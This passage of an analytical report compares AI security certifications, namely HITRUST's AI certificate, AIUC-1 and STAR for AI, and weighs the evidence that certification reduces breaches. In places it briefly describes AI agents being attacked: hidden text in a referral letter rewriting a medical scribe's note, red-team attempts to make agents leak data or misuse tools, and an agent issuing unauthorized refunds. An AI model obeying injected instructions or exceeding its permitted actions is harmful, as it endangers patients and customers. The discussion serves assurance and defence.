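The ai2 certificate is valid for one year with an e1 or i1 and two years with an r2. By the first anniversary of an r2, the company has to pass an interim assessment that includes some of the AI requirements, and HITRUST can revoke the ai2 certificate while leaving the r2 in place. A company can carve out its cloud platform in an e1 or i1 but not in an r2.

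HITRUST's *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* reports that the AI requirements had over 97% threat coverage in the second quarter of 2026. The figure comes from comparing the requirements with techniques in HITRUST's threat data. Like other mappings, it shows that the requirements are relevant, not what share of attacks they stop.

### From an added assessment to a standalone one

HITRUST used to say that companies could not get the AI certificate by itself. It argued that an AI model reaches its users through an application, cloud services and a data center, and that a weakness in any of them can undermine the model's security. Because AI systems face AI threats in addition to ordinary ones, HITRUST reasoned, they should undergo an AI assessment in addition to an ordinary one.

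HITRUST also followed this argument when it compiled the 44 requirements. It left out safeguards against general threats, such as source code leaking from a badly configured repository, because the underlying assessment already covered them. A company could therefore meet all 44 without being protected against such a leak.

In 2026 HITRUST began offering the certificate separately. HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* gives mainly practical reasons. Companies adopt AI at different speeds, and some need to answer customers' questions about it before they are ready for a broader certification. Buyers also want to know whether someone has evaluated the AI system itself, which they can't learn from a general security report.

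These are good reasons to want a standalone certificate, but they don't address the earlier argument. HITRUST's *Robust AI System Security Assurance* claims that either route gives the AI controls a "robust base" of established security practices. For the added version, that base is the e1, i1 or r2. HITRUST doesn't explain what the base is for the standalone version, and its announcement doesn't give a pass mark or validity period.

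The best argument for the change is probably that many AI suppliers already have a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, and repeating that work under HITRUST's rules would add cost but little security. But the buyer then has to combine the separate assessments. A hospital that receives a standalone certificate should ask for recent evidence about the application and servers around the model, and check that this evidence covers the same product.

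The same web page also contrasts HITRUST with ISO 42001, saying that governance shows intent, while HITRUST "proves AI systems are secure in practice". That claim is too strong, because a company can earn the certificate with seven requirements missing. By contrast, HITRUST's specification recommends managing risk rather than seeking absolute security.

### AIUC-1

The main difference between AIUC-1 and the other two programs is that AIUC-1 certification includes attacking the product. The standard has 51 requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the requirements break down into 130 controls, half of them mandatory. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.

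First, the company's safeguards are compared with the standard, and the company fixes what is missing. AIUC then attacks the system in production, for example by trying to make it leak data or misuse its tools. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. According to Limebear, the process takes four to eight weeks and the auditor decides whether to certify. However, AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, states that AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the assessment materials.

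AIUC's submission describes possible evidence for an agent that could make an unauthorized refund. The company seeking certification would produce the settings that restrict the agent's tools, its transaction limits, and records of its tool calls. A tester would then attempt forbidden actions. Human approval of sensitive actions is only a supplementary control, so a certified agent may be able to issue refunds without it.

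ElevenLabs went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. By the rule of thumb from the section on prompt injection, a category with no failures in 417 independent tests would have a true failure rate below about 0.7%. ElevenLabs publishes the number of tests but not the number of failures. Tested companies receive pass and fail rates for each category, so buyers should ask to see them.

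AIUC's quarterly release of 15 July 2026 includes controls on secrets such as passwords and on the security of code that agents write. Frequent revision suits a field where new attacks appear every few months, but it means two certificates with the same name may be based on different requirements. AIUC recommends that assessment records identify the version of the criteria, and buyers should ask which version was used.

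The program grew quickly in 2026. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certificate in May, and Lovable (2026), whose agents write software, followed in July. Bramwell (2026) reported in November that BlackLine, a financial operations platform, had been certified. Each company said it was the first of its kind to be certified, which suggests that most buyers can't yet compare two certified products of the same type.

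The number of auditors grew too. Sensiba names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other auditors. Sensiba began with provisional accreditation, which AIUC-1 auditors can hold during their first observed audit, and Sensiba (2026) announced full accreditation on 4 November. The British Standards Institution (BSI, not to be confused with the German agency behind AIC4) also audits operational controls for the certificate.

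According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the joint offering with the AICPA mentioned in the last section combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, so it would cover much of the general IT security that AIUC-1 leaves out.

### One company with several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. If it were stricter, it would certify fewer agents and sell less insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser considers this combination of roles the program's most consequential weakness. He compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which collected fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings.

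AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC loses money if a certified agent causes damage. This is a better safeguard than the rating agencies had, but how well it works depends on how much of that loss AIUC bears. It also does little about harms that don't lead to insurance claims, such as a support agent giving slightly wrong advice to thousands of people.

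Like AIUC, HITRUST writes its own requirements, accredits assessors and issues certificates, but it leaves the testing to outside firms. AIUC does all the technical testing, so if its tests miss a kind of attack, they could miss it for every certified agent. AIUC seems aware of this risk. In its submission, it discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence".

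Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so the supplier decides which of its products count as agents and which one to certify. In a proposal to the Financial Stability Board, however, AIUC defined an agent as software that pursues a given goal and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. It defined an agentic system as everything around the agent, including its tools, data, permissions and human oversight. Adopting both definitions in AIUC-1 would make it harder for a supplier to certify an agent without the tools that make it dangerous.

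Some certified companies also helped write the standard. Intercom calls itself a founding technical contributor, and ElevenLabs advises on the requirements for voice agents. This is common in industry standards. A voice company knows how voice agents fail, but it has little reason to propose a test that its own product would fail.

### Three certificates for a medical scribe

A hypothetical company sells hospitals an AI scribe that records a doctor's conversation with a patient. The scribe sends the transcript and the patient's earlier notes to a rented generative model to draft a new note for the doctor to sign. One hospital considering the scribe has 2,000 consultations a day. The table shows what the hospital could learn from each certificate.

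| The hospital's concern | STAR for AI Level 2 | HITRUST | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the recordings | The supplier's answers about its safeguards | Results of control tests, including the servers if the certificate is an added one | Results for data controls, but little about the servers |
| The scribe invents a prescription | Whether the supplier has a process for such risks | Whether people can intervene, but not how often it happens | Results of tests for false statements, perhaps not medical ones |
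| Hidden text in an old referral letter changes the note | The supplier's answers | Whether the scribe has filters and limited access | Results of simulated attacks |
| The scribe works worse for patients with strong accents | Whether the supplier assessed the effect on patients | Nothing, because fairness is out of scope | Results of tests for biased output, but not necessarily for accents |

The supplier would have to meet 44 HITRUST requirements, because the scribe adds confidential notes to the model's prompts. If the scribe sent only the transcript, the supplier could argue that the question about confidential data doesn't apply, because it is about training, tuning and retrieval. The supplier would then have to meet only 41. But the transcript is as private as the notes, so the hospital should still ask whether the supplier met the other three.

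The hospital would learn most about the risk of theft from HITRUST's AI certificate combined with an r2, because that assessment covers the recordings, the model and the servers, and can't exclude the cloud platform. If the supplier had only a standalone AI certificate, the hospital would need other evidence about where the supplier stores recordings and who can open them.

AIUC-1 is more informative about what the scribe writes because it includes outside tests for risks that the customer defines. The hospital could ask whether those tests covered its own worst cases. For example, if a patient says "I stopped taking warfarin in March", the scribe might record warfarin as a current medication. A general test for false statements could easily miss this error because almost every word in the note came from the conversation.

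The supplier might also decide that a scribe that only drafts notes isn't an agent and doesn't need AIUC-1. That would be reasonable until the supplier adds a feature that orders blood tests or sends prescriptions to a pharmacy. The hospital should then ask for AIUC-1 or similar tests that cover the new feature, and check that the scribe can't place an order without a doctor's approval. AIUC's submission lists detecting and reviewing high-risk outputs as optional, so a certified scribe may not do this.

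None of the certificates includes an error rate for the hospital's own patients. The hospital could measure one by having doctors check the scribe's notes from 300 consultations, with the patients' consent. If they found no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors would probably be below 1%. At 2,000 consultations a day, that could still mean up to 20 seriously wrong notes, so doctors would have to keep reading every note before signing it.

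If the hospital can require only one certificate, it should choose HITRUST's, added to an i1 or r2, because a theft could expose every patient's recordings at once, while a doctor may catch a wrong note. A small supplier may have none of the three. The hospital could then ask it to complete the AI-CAIQ for Level 1 and have its own security staff check the answers about recordings, access and the supplier's use of patient data.

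## What a certificate shows about security

The hospital in the last section wants a certificate because it hopes a certified supplier will be less likely to lose its patients' recordings. Auditors test whether the supplier has certain controls and, in some programs, whether those controls work. They don't directly test how likely the supplier is to lose recordings, so the hospital has to infer that from the certificate.

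### Four claims

Suppose a supplier's email assistant has a filter for prompt injection. A certificate might support four claims about it:

- The control exists: the supplier has installed the filter and switched it on.
- The control operated: the filter checked all incoming mail from January to December.
- The control works: the filter stops the attacks that people try.
- The organization suffers fewer breaches: the supplier loses data less often than it would have without the certificate.

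| Audit | Control exists | Control operated | Control works | Fewer breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Yes | No | Not usually | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Yes | Yes, from samples | Not usually | No |
| ISO 27001 and 42001 | Yes, from samples | Partly, at yearly visits | Not usually | No |
| STAR for AI Level 1 | Company's own answers | Company's own answers | No | No |
| HITRUST AI certificate | Yes | Yes, from samples | Partly, if the company measures it | No, but HITRUST counts reported breaches |
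| AIUC-1 | Yes | Partly, through quarterly tests | Yes, for the attacks tried | No |

A Type 2 examination can produce a lot of evidence that controls operated. FAIR Health, which handles patients' data, reports that its 2024 examination tested samples of about 200 control requirements over 12 months. But an accountant could confirm that a filter ran every day without testing it against an attack. HITRUST concedes that a control can keep running as intended while new threats make it inadequate.

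A SOC 2 report may not mention a breach. According to the accounting firm CohnReznick, whether a company needs to disclose an incident in the report is a matter of judgment. The factors include whether a control proved ineffective and whether the company had to tell regulators. Buyers should ask suppliers about breaches separately.

### How HITRUST counts breaches

According to HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026), 99.62% of certified environments did not report a breach in 2025. An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers, so the figure excludes breaches elsewhere in the same company.

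HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Certified organizations are contractually required to report any breach they identify in the certified environment. Outside assessors check for breaches at the one-year review of an r2, HITRUST's most demanding assessment, which accounts for about two-thirds of active certificates. HITRUST also monitors public sources.

All three can miss a breach that a company never noticed or decided to hide. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is three to 30 times the reported number. Applying those multiples to HITRUST's figure would give a rate between 1.1% and 11%. The contractual duty probably keeps HITRUST's undercount near the low end.

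The larger problem is that HITRUST has no control group. It compares its 0.38% breach rate for certified environments with four surveys in which 40% to 47% of companies reported a breach. All four surveys cover whole companies, and the British one, whose 43% is more than 100 times HITRUST's rate, counts attacks as well as breaches. As HITRUST describes them, two of the surveys also have no time limit, so they might count a breach from years ago.

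HITRUST also checked the 50 largest of the 710 health care breaches that the US government published in 2025, and found none in a certified environment. This shows little unless one knows what share of health care environments are certified, which the report doesn't give. If it were 1%, and certification made no difference, the chance of finding none among 50 would be

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

If it were 5%, the chance would be only 8%, and the result would be fairly good evidence for HITRUST.

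The improvement from 99.41% in 2024 to 99.62% in 2025 is similarly hard to judge. With 1,000 environments, it would mean about four breaches instead of six, which could easily be chance.

### How selection could produce the result

Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and careful companies are more likely to seek one and pass. Consider 1,000 invented companies. Of these, 300 are careful and have a 1% chance of a breach each year, while the other 700 are careless and have a 10% chance. Suppose 100 of the careful companies get a certificate that changes nothing about their security. Their breach rate is 1%, while the rate for the other 900 companies is

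(200 × 1% + 700 × 10%) ÷ 900 = 8%.

The certified companies suffer breaches one-eighth as often, even though the certificate had no effect.

Selection can also make certificates look less effective than they are. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* found that companies that manage other companies' data as part of their business were more likely to have SOC audits. Such companies are probably attractive targets. Nearly a quarter of HITRUST's certificates are in health care, which also attracts many attacks. HITRUST may therefore be right that certification reduces breaches, but its figures can't show by how much.

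These figures show even less about AI. The Trust Report describes the AI certificate but doesn't give the number HITRUST has issued or the number of certified AI systems that had a breach. The 99.62% figure is for 2025, so it can't cover the standalone AI certificate, which HITRUST introduced in 2026. HITRUST still puts the figure below its announcement of that certificate, under the heading "The Only Certification Proven to Work". The count may also miss some AI failures, because a medical scribe could obey hidden instructions and write a false note without disclosing any data.

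### Why "covered" does not mean "stopped"

HITRUST (2026) also reported that its AI requirements cover over 97% of adversarial techniques, after reviewing 4,761 threat articles and 399,764 indicators of attack techniques in the first quarter of 2026. HITRUST (2026) again reported over 97% in the second quarter, after reviewing 4,926 articles and 435,141 indicators.

HITRUST uses the articles and indicators to see which techniques attackers are using, so the 97% is the share of techniques covered, not of attacks stopped. HITRUST counts a technique as covered if it can link the technique to a requirement. It makes these links through the mitigations listed in ATLAS and in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of ordinary intrusion techniques.

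The mitigations for phishing that uses AI are user training and deepfake detection. The one requirement HITRUST lists beside them is yearly AI security training for security staff, data scientists and the teams that build and deploy AI. An accounts clerk who gets a call in the chief executive's cloned voice may never have taken that training. HITRUST's general assessments include broader phishing training, but a company with only the standalone AI certificate might not have it.

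In the same analysis, the e1 general assessment covers 98.19% of techniques, and the i1, which has more than 130 additional requirements, covers 100%. Those requirements raise coverage by less than two percentage points, which suggests that coverage does not measure how much protection they add.

The coverage figure also depends on which techniques are counted. For ordinary attacks, the Trust Report counts only techniques "that can be mitigated". If HITRUST calculates the AI figure in the same way, an attack with no known mitigation doesn't lower the score. Suppose a catalog has 100 techniques, 20 of them without a mitigation, and HITRUST's requirements address 78 of the other 80. Coverage would be 97.5%, although 22 techniques had no matching requirement.

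Even a relevant requirement protects a company only if the company carries it out. HITRUST calculates that a yearly review of all accounts and privileges addresses 30.6% of the techniques in ATT&CK, but this figure doesn't account for whether companies do the review. In 2025 this requirement led to more corrective action plans than any other, so many companies had not fully implemented it.

Security researchers haven't settled what coverage should mean either. MITRE CTID, a research center at the organization that publishes both catalogs, lists the meaning of "coverage" of an ATT&CK technique among its questions on detection for 2026.

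### What independent research has found

Some of the best evidence comes from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme that certifies basic technical controls. The government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* reports that organizations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) explains that an earlier figure of 80% came from comparing certified organizations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

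This is a much better comparison than HITRUST's, because both groups had the same insurance and the outcome was a claim rather than a survey answer. But selection could still explain much of the difference. The Record reported that around the scheme's tenth anniversary, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organizations had a certificate. The fewer than 1% that volunteered are probably more careful than the rest. The figure also leaves out incidents that didn't lead to a claim.

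The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) could eventually help to separate the effect of certification from differences in which organizations get certified, because it interviews the same organizations repeatedly. The latest round covered 521 businesses and 273 charities, and 556 of them had taken part before. Organizations that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to have improved their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls by a later interview. A study that compared certificates with past breaches could therefore find that certified companies had suffered more breaches, because the breaches prompted them to get certified.

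Other studies provide less direct evidence. Pandey's thesis on ISO 27001 compares certified and uncertified organizations across 40 major breaches. It can't produce a breach rate, because that would also require knowing how many similar certified organizations had no breach. *sec-certs* (2023) found that nobody had systematically studied how secure certified security products were, and introduced a tool to collect the data.

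The auditor's skill may matter more than the certificate. *The Effect of Auditor Cybersecurity Expertise on Audit Fees and Cyber Incidents* studied auditors with experience of breaches, using data on US incidents from 2006 to 2017. These auditors charged higher fees to clients that hadn't had a breach, and those fees were associated with fewer later breaches. This might be because the audits were more thorough, or because better-run companies chose more expensive auditors.

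The research makes it plausible that certifying basic controls prevents some breaches, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many. None of these studies measured the effect of an AI security certificate.

### Delve and the quality of audit reports

A certificate may not even show that a control exists if the auditor didn't properly check it. This is the issue in a dispute over Delve, a startup valued at $300 million whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused the company of producing fake evidence and of writing conclusions for auditors who approved reports without proper checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

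Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* and The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) presented the accusations against Delve as unproven. The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, also reported that the startup accelerator Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve.

Delve disputes the accusations. It attributed the similarities between reports to standard templates and replied that "draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'", according to AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*. Co-founder Karun Kaushik later posted an apology to customers, writing that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard". TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that the company also offered free repeat audits and penetration tests, and removed some audit firms from its network.

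Delve is right that templates can be legitimate. A template for board minutes saves time if the board met and discussed security, but the completed minutes are false evidence if the meeting never took place. The auditor can check by asking two of the listed attendees what the board decided.

Inc. reports that the AI companies Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x announced they were leaving Delve for other platforms. The allegations against Delve don't show that any of these companies had weak security or suffered a breach. A company could have good controls even if its report was worthless, but its customers couldn't tell that from the report. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable.

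Accountants had wider concerns about the market. Sean Linton, who chairs an AICPA committee on assurance, warned in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* that speed may come "at the expense of quality and objectivity". Carl Mayes of the AICPA told the journal that some firms rely too heavily on compliance platforms instead of their own judgment. The AICPA planned to expand its oversight of reviews of SOC 2 work from June 2026, according to CertPro.

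But auditors do report problems. In a 2024 benchmark study described in Mondaq's *The evolution of SOC reporting*, 10.9% of SOC opinions were qualified (meaning that the auditor found a significant problem), up from 8% a year earlier. Failed reviews of user access were the most common reason.

### The checklist criticism

Critics of certification complain that companies prepare for audits rather than attacks. A company might catch up on its access reviews the week before the assessor arrives, or buy a filter because a requirement mentions one. HITRUST's average r2 score is consistent with this complaint. It is about 74.2, close to the 75 a company gets for doing everything required without measuring the results. Certified companies may be that thorough, or they may have learned what assessors look for, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

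The best defense of checklists is that they force companies to do useful work they would otherwise postpone. HITRUST reports that returning i1 customers average 50% fewer corrective action plans than i1 customers overall, and that the difference for the r2 is 11%. This suggests that companies fix problems between assessments, although some of those that struggled may not have returned. An audit that resembles an attack, as in AIUC-1, also helps because companies preparing for it also prepare for at least some attackers.

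The other complaint is that the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose the client by being strict. Schoenfeld notes that SOC auditors must follow the same independence rules as auditors of financial statements. Accountants also review each other's work and can lose their licenses. These are real safeguards, but a customer can rarely tell whether they worked for a particular report.

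HITRUST responds by reviewing every assessment centrally before it issues a certificate. In 2025 it returned 14.2% of submissions to assessors at check-in because of possible quality problems. About 16% of its reviewers' later queries were about requirements that assessors had marked as not applicable, so the reviewers do check one of the easiest ways to make an audit look better than it should. But HITRUST also earns money from certificates, so its review doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

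An independent supervisor would be a stronger remedy. Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, recommend one for the payment card industry's security standard. Only 32.4% of organizations fully complied with that standard in 2022. For AI certificates, a supervisor could assign auditors at random and repeat a few of their tests each year. Companies would still pay for their audits, but they couldn't choose a lenient auditor.

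### Data that would settle the question

The most convincing evidence would come from a randomized trial. An insurer or a government could find companies that want a certificate but can't afford one, pay to certify a random half, and count breaches the same way in both groups. If 4% of uncertified companies suffer a breach each year and certification halves that, the trial would need about 1,140 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. If the starting rate were as low as HITRUST's 0.38%, it would need more than 12,000 in each group.

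A cheaper option is for insurers to publish claims for certified and uncertified companies that have the same policy and are matched by size, industry and earlier incidents. HITRUST could also follow companies that narrowly failed its assessments and compare them with those that narrowly passed, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. It would have to persuade companies to keep reporting their breaches after failing.

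There are probably too few certified AI systems for a trial that compares breach rates. Researchers could instead attack certified and comparable uncertified products with the same new methods, without telling the suppliers in advance which methods they will use. With 200 products in each group, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference if 30% of uncertified products and 18% of certified ones disclosed protected data. This would only show whether certified products resist attacks better, so HITRUST and AIUC should also publish how many AI systems they have certified and how many of those had a serious incident each year, including incidents in which no data leaked.
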